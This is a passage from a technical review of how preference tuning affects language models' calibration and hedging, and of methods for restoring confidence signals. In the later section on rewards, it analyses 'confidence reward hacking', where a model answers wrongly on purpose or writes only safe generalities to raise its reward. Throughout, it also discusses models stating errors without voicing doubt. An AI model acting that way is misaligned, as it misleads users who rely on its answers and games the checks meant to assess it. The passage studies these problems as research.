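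If all confidence levels occur, the lowest possible cMFG score is 0.25, for a model whose wording is always as wrong as possible. Several reported scores are lower, including 0.00 for two models on one dataset, so some confidence levels must have been missing or counted as zero. Part of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from how their confidence was distributed.

### A private meaning for "I think"

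A model might use hedges consistently but mean something different by them than people do. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure, a human judge would call it underconfident, but a user could learn what it meant by the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 tuned models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model and dataset, they averaged the model's confidence over sentences containing a given hedge, then used that average to predict its confidence in other sentences with the same hedge.

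The codes worked fairly well within a dataset but often not across datasets. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges differed little from one another in average confidence. If a model is about 90% sure whatever hedge it uses, the predictions will be accurate, but readers can't use its choice of hedge to judge how sure it is.

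Most models' expressions ranked in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3 32B, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. For this model, the presence of a hedge carried some information, but the choice between "probably" and "I think" carried little.

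### Annotators and reward models dislike hedges

The reward used in preference tuning is an obvious possible cause. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, distinguish "weakeners" such as "I'm not sure, but maybe" from "strengtheners" such as "I'm certain". They first asked nine assistants multiple-choice questions, mostly with prompts that invited such expressions. Strengtheners appeared in 20% of the responses and weakeners in 14%. Answers with a strengthener were wrong 47% of the time.

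They also showed 25 people the opening words of answers to difficult questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on answers that opened with strengtheners nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements about as often. These readers treated an answer without a hedge as confident, so unvoiced doubt counts as confident fabrication even if the model never claims to be certain.

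Zhou and colleagues compared models at different training stages to trace the origin of the confident style. The base GPT-3 and its supervised successor used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions. However, the GPT models may not have been consecutive checkpoints, and the Llama comparison includes the effects of SFT as well as RLHF. The questions were also multiple-choice, although the models answered in free text.

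One public reward model's scores could explain the reversal. They averaged 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners. The scored responses seem to have been only opening phrases such as "I think it's", with no answer, so the exact gaps may not carry over to complete responses. But even a small penalty can matter. Under the RLHF formula given earlier, with β = 1, if a model hedges half its answers and each hedge lowers the reward by 1 point, the share of hedged answers falls to 27%. The model's confidence in each answer needn't change, so it would state some errors without voicing its doubt.

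The preference data behind the reward model contain the same bias in a weaker form. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The annotators therefore disliked expressed uncertainty but did not favor expressed certainty, so a plain assertion with neither is the safest style.

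These figures don't prove that annotators object to the hedge itself. A writer who hedges may know less and give a worse answer, and Zhou and colleagues didn't compare texts that differed only in the hedge. Also, at least one of the four datasets was synthetic rather than human.

### Rewards for a high stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence on reward models. The study took pairs of preferred and rejected responses and appended a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When a reward model compared two copies of the same response, it consistently favoured the one with the higher score, even if annotators had rejected that response. When the rejected response had the high score and the preferred one the low score, the reward model picked the rejected response much more often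 than it did without the scores.

They then used PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to train models that had only been through SFT. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. PPO-M and PPO-C are their two fixes.

| Test | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, PPO | ECE, SFT | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, PPO-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
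| SciQ | 87.3% | 91.1% | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8% | 76.4% | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.1% | 46.5% | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0% | 50.5% | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| Object counting | 48.3% | 49.1% | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| GSM8K | 12.2% | 11.0% | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

Ordinary PPO lowered Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of twelve comparisons, counting the runs with step-by-step reasoning. By this measure, Leng and colleagues' statement that PPO worsened calibration is mostly untrue for Llama. For Mistral 7B, ECE rose or fell by less than 0.015 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K.

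The bias still seems to have had an effect. Assuming Llama was overconfident in every bin, PPO raised its average stated confidence in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. Accuracy usually rose by more, so the ECE fell. The model had little room to become more confident, since its average confidence after SFT was already above 85% on every test.

PPO-M repairs the reward model. Further training teaches it to prefer the high number on responses that annotators preferred and the low number on those they rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward instead:

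adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average of r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response without its confidence score, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response earns 1 point more than the recent average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8. If it earns 1 point less, stating 90% subtracts 0.8 and stating 10% adds 0.8.

Both repairs lowered the ECE on all six tests in the table, and scores on a test of general conversation stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But the repairs mainly lowered the confidence the models stated. With PPO-C, the AUROC on these six tests was between 0.49 and 0.59, so stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

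PPO-C's formula may limit what it can achieve. The adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so whenever an answer's expected reward is even slightly above average, stating 100% maximizes the reward. With a reward based on the Brier score, a model that is right 60% of the time would instead get the highest average reward by stating 60%. Both repairs also use the reward model's score in place of the truth, so they can reward high confidence in a persuasive falsehood.

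### Whether tuning adds false claims

A model that writes more false claims isn't necessarily worse calibrated. To test whether tuning makes long answers less factual, the main studies count errors but don't measure confidence, so they are evidence about how much models fabricate, not about their calibration.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLAME* that standard post-training encourages false claims at two stages. During SFT, a model learns to reproduce human-written answers containing facts it doesn't know. During preference tuning, the reward often favours longer and more detailed answers. In a pilot experiment on biographies, they trained a model on texts written with the help of retrieved documents, and its biographies became less accurate even though these texts were more accurate than its own. FLAME instead uses the model's own answers as SFT examples for factual requests and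 adds preference pairs that reward factual accuracy. This made answers more factual without making them less helpful overall.

Preference tuning can also reduce errors when the preferences are about facts. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, scored their claims automatically, and trained the model with DPO to prefer the more factual answers. At 7 billion parameters, the model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies than Llama 2 Chat. DPO worsened calibration in the Mistral line, but this result shows that DPO itself doesn't make a model fabricate.

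One version of the method needs no outside source. It ranks answers by how consistently the model's own outputs confirm the claims in them. This can train the model to leave out claims it is uncertain about, so that it states fewer of them without expressing doubt. The ranking can't penalize a false claim that the model confirms every time.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions come to resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning. The model learned to produce plausible specifics if those answers contained specific facts, and to say "I don't know" if that was the answer given. Reward models can also go wrong on unfamiliar subjects by giving claims about them undeservedly high scores. For long answers, Kang and colleagues therefore used reward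 models designed to avoid such overestimates, which reduced false claims.

This suggests that a model's style of fabrication is partly learned. Assistants that saw many confident biographies of obscure people during training would write more of them, whether or not preference tuning followed. *IUQ* (2026) found that models were more likely to fabricate in biographies, mostly of lesser-known people, than in answers on popular topics, which matches FActScore's results for rare subjects. In the biographies, models were also more likely to mix fabricated claims with sound ones.

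### Errors in a calibrated model

Base models also fabricate, even when they are well calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging whether a given statement is valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help with the judging. They expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

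A calibrated model can still fabricate facts. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it can spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. The date it names will usually be wrong, but its confidence in that date is below 0.3%, which is about how often it will be right. Repeated samples would almost always give different dates. A calibrated base model's errors on such facts therefore mostly reflect uncertainty that the wording doesn't express. If later training makes the model give the same wrong date every time, resampling no longer detects the error.

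The other half of the argument concerns the incentives after pretraining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarize it as follows. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than an honest refusal. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a threshold t and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess at 40% confidence would lose 1.4 points on average, while an answer at 90% would gain 0.6.

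The incentive to guess doesn't by itself create overconfidence. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model loses nothing by writing "probably 3 May, but I'm only 10% sure", as long as the grader accepts the date. This grading explains why models answer so often, and so make more errors, but we need something like the penalty on hedges that Zhou and colleagues measured to explain why they leave out the doubt.

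Yona and colleagues (2026) doubt that teaching models to abstain can solve the problem. Abstention works well only if a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and models' AUROC for this distinction is typically between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulate a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. A penalty for wrong answers can make a model more cautious, but it doesn't by itself make the model better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

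They would rather have the model answer and express its doubt. Errors that now hide the model's doubt would then be hedged, and correct answers would be kept, but agreed falsehoods would remain. The proposal also assumes that the doubt survives tuning, and they list the loss of base models' uncertainty during post-training as an open problem. Their argument covers short factual questions and excludes long answers.

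Yona and colleagues suggest that in a long text the model could flag one date or one line of code and state the rest plainly. This is their reply to the objection that users prefer decisive answers, a preference that may partly explain why assistants sound as they do. The model would have to hedge only the doubtful claims, which tuned models rarely managed even in short answers.

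## Whether lost calibration can be recovered by rescaling or retraining

Trying to recalibrate a tuned model also helps show what preference tuning did to it. The simplest method is rescaling, which lowers every confidence score by the same rule. This can make confidence match accuracy again, but it can't help a reader find false claims if the model no longer gives them lower confidence than true ones. Researchers can also retrain the model to express its confidence, and three groups have done this for long text with some success. But retraining can teach the model a new signal as well as bring out one it already had, so its success is weaker evidence about the effect of preference tuning.

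### Inflated and scrambled confidences

An order-preserving rescaling changes confidence scores but keeps claims ranked in the same order. It can lower ECE but can't change AUROC, which depends only on that ranking. If a signal's AUROC on the same claims falls after tuning, the signal has lost information that order-preserving rescaling can't recover.

The RLHF formula given earlier can produce either kind of damage. With β = 1 and a 1-point advantage for the top answer, it raised confidences of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 to 0.54, 0.80 and 0.96. These are too high but in the right order, and dividing the odds of each by 2.72 restores the original values. Now suppose a model is 80% sure of one answer and 60% sure of another, but the second gets 2 extra points because it sounds more convincing. The second rises to 92% while the first stays at 80%, and dividing both odds by the same number can't restore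 their original order.

The results from comparing finished Llama releases are mixed. After tuning, Llama 2's confidence was less useful for deciding which questions to skip, which suggests lost information, although lower accuracy could have a similar effect. Llama 3.1's confidence was about as useful as before, or more so. Even when one signal loses information, another signal from the same model may still carry it.

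### One temperature for an RLHF model

The best-known rescaling raises or lowers the model's temperature T:

new probability of an option ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If a model assigns 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the 97% to 68%. The same option still has the highest probability, so accuracy doesn't change.

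Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. They tested this on three evaluations, which were probably multiple-choice, since the paper's experiments with sampled answers used only base models. The result is more convincing because they used one temperature for all three, whereas fitting each separately could have hidden differences between them. They also cite an earlier finding that RLHF models had about the same gender bias score as a base model run at a lower temperature. Both results suggest that this round of RLHF mainly sharpened the probabilities the model already had.

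They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't repair. They report calibration curves but not AUROC, so we don't know how well the model separated right answers from wrong ones before or after RLHF.

Temperature scaling can change the order of a model's confidence scores across multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives its top answer 62% on one question and splits the rest evenly among three other options. On a second question, it gives 60% to one option and 40% to another. At T = 2.5, the first top answer falls to 39% and the second to 54%, which reverses their order. AUROC can therefore change a little, in either direction.

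### Temperature and sampled answers

In free text, one of the two places to apply a temperature is the share of samples that give the same answer. Dividing the log-odds of a 90% share by 2.5, for example, lowers it to 71%. This preserves the order of answers but can't separate ties. If a tuned model's true probabilities for two answers are 99% and 99.9%, ten samples will all agree about 90% of the time for the first and 99% for the second. Both answers will therefore usually have a measured confidence of 100% and remain tied after any rescaling.

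The second option, semantic temperature scaling, changes the token probabilities before the answers are grouped by meaning. The researcher chooses the temperature that best calibrates semantic confidence on questions with known answers. This makes the samples more varied, so it can break ties, but the result also depends on how the model spreads probability across wordings. In the earlier invented example, a model was 90% sure of Paris, split over three wordings with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15, and gave Lyon 10%. If we treat the choice of wording as a single step, a temperature of 2.5 lowers its confidence in Paris to 82%. A model that puts the whole 90% on one wording drops to 71%. Preference tuning often makes wording more uniform, so the same temperature could have a stronger effect on the tuned model even if its confidence in the answer had not changed.

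A high temperature also ruins long text. If a token has a probability of 95% and 50 alternatives share the rest equally, a temperature of 2.5 lowers it to 24%, and a biography sampled at that temperature would soon stop making sense. Researchers could instead ask a short question about each claim and apply the temperature only to the answers.

Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones in chat and instruction-tuned models with an average AUROC of 0.79, so their samples still carried information that rescaling might be able to use. The missing test would fit one temperature to a model before preference tuning and another to the same model afterwards, then compare ECE and AUROC on new questions. If the two models matched after rescaling, preference tuning would only have sharpened the distribution over answers.

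### Scoring the reader's forecast

Rescaling doesn't change what the reader sees. To put calibrated confidence into the text itself, Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score the forecasts that readers make from it. For example, the model writes a paragraph about a famous novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea. A reader then has to name the book using only the paragraph, and may divide the probability among several titles. The reward is

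log(probability the reader gives to the right answer)

If the model's best answer is right 60% of the time, a text that leads readers to assign it a 60% probability gets an average log score of −0.67, while one that leads them to assign it 95% gets −1.23. These figures assume that whenever the best answer is wrong, the rest of the readers' probability is on the right one. Apart from its sign, this score is the pretraining loss applied to a reader's forecast instead of the next token. Training on it restores the incentive that probably calibrates base models.

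Training has two stages and uses questions from TriviaQA. In the first stage, the base version of Llama 2 7B writes many paragraphs on the same subject, and a stronger model merges them into one that expresses confidence according to how often each claim appeared. Llama then learns to write such paragraphs directly. The second stage uses reinforcement learning with the forecast reward, and smaller models replace the reader during training to save money. In the table, the TriviaQA results use a language model as the reader. The biography results are measured claim by claim, and biographies were not part of the training.

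| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | Biography accuracy | Biography ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 52.3% | 0.477 | 36.3% | 0.637 |
| Reinforcement learning for correctness only | 63.3% | 0.367 | 39.9% | 0.601 |
| Merged paragraphs | 61.0% | 0.166 | 44.5% | 0.301 |
| Merged paragraphs, then forecast reward | 64.7% | 0.108 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

With human readers on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.116 for the fully trained model and 0.404 for the one trained only for correctness.

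In the first two rows, accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on both tasks, so readers must have taken nearly every claim as certain. These models expressed no usable doubt, though their probabilities or samples may still have contained some. Most of the improvement came from training on the merged paragraphs, which teaches the model to state how much its own samples agree. Reinforcement learning then lowered the ECE further and raised accuracy.

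The method starts from a base model, so it doesn't repair a preference-tuned one, but its results show that reinforcement learning can improve calibration when the reward depends on it. Band and colleagues attribute part of the gain in biography accuracy to a larger share of less precise claims, which are easier to get right but less informative.

### A number after every sentence

In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train two models that are already assistants, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, to rate after each sentence, from 0 to 10, how confident they are that it is true. The training prompts ask about things that people had discussed with chatbots, such as a medical condition or a court case.

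One version uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. A frozen copy of the model checks each sentence against evidence, and a logarithmic reward favours confidence scores close to its verdict. Another version uses DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair contain the same sentences, but the preferred one has confidence scores from a fact-check by GPT-4o and the rejected one has random wrong scores.

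Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by using each one to rate the sentences of the same biographies. The table gives the results for Llama. ECE-M is the version of ECE for graded answers, and the last column is the rank correlation between confidence and factual accuracy.

| Confidence in each sentence | ECE-M | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number requested from the original model | 0.253 | 0.11 |
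| Agreement among the original model's samples | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Number after supervised training | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| Number after GRPO | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| Number after DPO | 0.073 | 0.66 |

Like AUROC, rank correlation doesn't change under an order-preserving rescaling, so the rise from 0.11 to 0.65 means the stated numbers gained information. But the original model's samples already ranked the sentences almost as well, so that model could still separate much of what it got right from what it got wrong, even though its stated numbers barely did. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the samples' signal with the trained numbers, the correlation rose to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the samples and 0.67 for the numbers, which shows that the trained numbers don't merely copy the samples.

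On short TriviaQA questions, the supervised version had a very low ECE of 0.020, but its AUROC was only 0.56. The DPO version had a higher ECE, 0.069, but separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.71.

The training had little visible effect on answer length or accuracy. Llama's answers averaged 134 words before GRPO and 131 after, and their factual accuracy stayed at about 0.73. A sentence can contain several claims, though, so one confidence score may cover both a correct birthplace and a wrong date.

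### Pairs that share their claims

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to list separate claims, each with a confidence, before it writes the answer. Their method, CURE, first teaches Llama 3.1 8B Instruct this format. They then check the claims, have a larger model correct the confidences and the reasoning behind them, and use DPO to train Llama to prefer the corrected list over the original. Both lists contain the same claims, so Llama can learn the preference only by changing the confidences.

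A reward for the whole answer doesn't isolate confidence in this way. Suppose one answer contains ten claims at 95% confidence, of which eight are true, and another contains ten at 60%, of which six are true. The first is overconfident by 15 percentage points and the second is perfectly calibrated. If the reward for each claim is 1 minus its squared error, the first answer gets a total of 8.2 and the second gets 7.6, because confident true claims have tiny errors. Adding a reward for true claims widens the gap. Training can then raise the reward by making more claims true while expressing high confidence in all of them.

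When Liu and Wang rewarded accuracy and calibration together, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. The table compares how several kinds of training perform on FactBench, a test of long factual answers.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format only | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| Whole-answer reward for accuracy and calibration | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.621 |
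| Whole-answer reward for calibration | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.602 |
| Pairs with shared claims | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| Pairs with shared claims, then a reward for true claims | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

Training on the pairs improved AUROC but slightly raised ECE, while the whole-answer reward for calibration lowered ECE but worsened AUROC. Liu and Wang prefer AUROC because a model can get a low ECE by always stating its average accuracy. But AUROC measures ranking, so training on the pairs improved how the model ranked its claims, not its calibration in the strict sense. Some of the change in AUROC may also come from differences in the claims, since each model wrote its own.

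In the last stage, the reward for true claims doesn't apply to the tokens that express confidence. This keeps the model from raising its stated confidence just because its claims are getting better.

On biographies, CURE raised accuracy from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the original Llama's token probabilities had a better ECE (0.124 against 0.189) and a slightly better AUROC (0.691 against 0.676) than CURE's stated confidences. Liu and Wang explain that the original model was less accurate and gave uniformly low confidences. That could account for the ECE but not the AUROC, which would be close to 0.5 if the confidences were uniform. For Llama, CURE apparently produced a signal of similar quality in a form that users can read. For Qwen3 4B, however, CURE raised the AUROC on biographies from 0.513, barely above chance, to 0.672, which rescaling could not have done.

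### Rewards that favour wrong answers

A reward for calibration can backfire if the model can get more reward for an answer that is certain to be wrong than for one that might be right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They work out which rewards avoid it in tasks where the model gives one answer and one confidence. The table, derived from their formulas, shows the average reward for a model that states its true chance of being right.

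| Reward | 0% chance | 30% chance | 60% chance | 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log score | 0 | −0.61 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Log score, plus 1 if right | 0 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Brier score (negative), plus 1 if right | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

All four rewards favour honest confidence once the answer is fixed. With the log score alone, however, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores higher than any honest attempt that might fail. Adding 1 point for a right answer fixes this only when the model has at least about a 65% chance of being right. The last two rewards always rise with the chance of being right, so the model has an incentive to try. The hybrid gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. This penalises confident errors severely without giving the model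 a reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

In experiments on mathematics and on questions about supplied texts, Tan and colleagues found that models can hack the vulnerable rewards, while the other rewards were resistant to hacking. They also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models tended to err in the expected direction. Penalizing overconfidence more heavily could be useful where a confident mistake does more harm than an unnecessary hedge.

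Band and colleagues' log score is safe from this kind of hacking because the question is fixed and the reader must assign probability to its correct answer, so a deliberately wrong paragraph would receive a very low reward. LoVeC is more vulnerable because the model chooses its own sentences. Under its published reward formula, a sentence that the model knows is false and marks 0 receives about 31.6 points, while an honest sentence with a 60% chance of being true, marked 6, receives about 28 on average. An obvious truth marked 10 receives 33, so the model could also gain by writing only safe generalities. The length and accuracy of its answers stayed stable, which suggests that neither happened much in one pass through the training data, but longer training might lead to either.

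The choice of reward function also affects calibration. With a log reward, LoVeC's calibration error (ECE-M) on its main test set was 0.025, compared with 0.087 for a squared penalty and 0.108 for a penalty equal to the gap between confidence and verdict. The gap penalty encourages extreme confidence scores. If a sentence is true 60% of the time, stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.40, while stating 60% gives 0.48. The squared penalty does favour stating 60%, so the log reward probably does better than it because it punishes confident errors more severely.

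CURE's reward for true claims controls coverage. Each true claim earns 1 − ε and each false one loses ε, so a claim is worth making only if its chance of being true is greater than ε. Liu and Wang set ε to 0.6. When ε was 1.0, even a claim certain to be true earned nothing, and the model became more conservative and covered fewer of the relevant facts. After training, users can also remove claims below a chosen confidence, which raises accuracy but leaves out some true claims.

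### A recovered signal or a new one

None of these three studies compares its trained model with the same model before preference tuning, so none shows that training restored a lost signal. The LoVeC result comes closest to showing that a signal survived preference tuning, because the assistant's samples were already good at ranking its sentences before the new training. But the result doesn't show how well the base model's samples would have done.

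A model can also learn to predict errors without using its own uncertainty. For example, it may learn that exact dates are often wrong and that statements about famous people are usually right. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this in 2022. They took two models, A and B, of the same size but with different pretraining data, and trained each to predict from a trivia question alone whether A would answer it correctly. They then did the same for B's answers.

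| Model trained to predict | AUROC for A's answers | AUROC for B's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B predicted A's successes as well as A did, and predicted its own slightly better than A did. The models therefore probably learned mostly how hard questions are in general, and a little about themselves. If a retrained assistant draws on similar general knowledge, its confidence could be well calibrated even if preference tuning had erased its original uncertainty.

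Confidence estimates learned through training may not carry over to new tasks. When Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model only on trivia, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on a passage-completion test. Training on four tasks, including passage completion, raised the AUROC on that test to 0.853. Band and colleagues' model was also less well calibrated on questions further from its training data, with an ECE of 0.108 on TriviaQA and 0.342 on biomedical questions.

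The same exchange of labels could help show whether preference tuning removes a model's knowledge of its own errors or leaves that knowledge unexpressed. Researchers could train a model from just before tuning and one from just after it to predict errors in the same fixed texts. If only the earlier model predicted its own errors better than the other model did, tuning probably removed some self-knowledge. If both models had this advantage, the knowledge survived, and the remaining problem would be getting the tuned model to express it.
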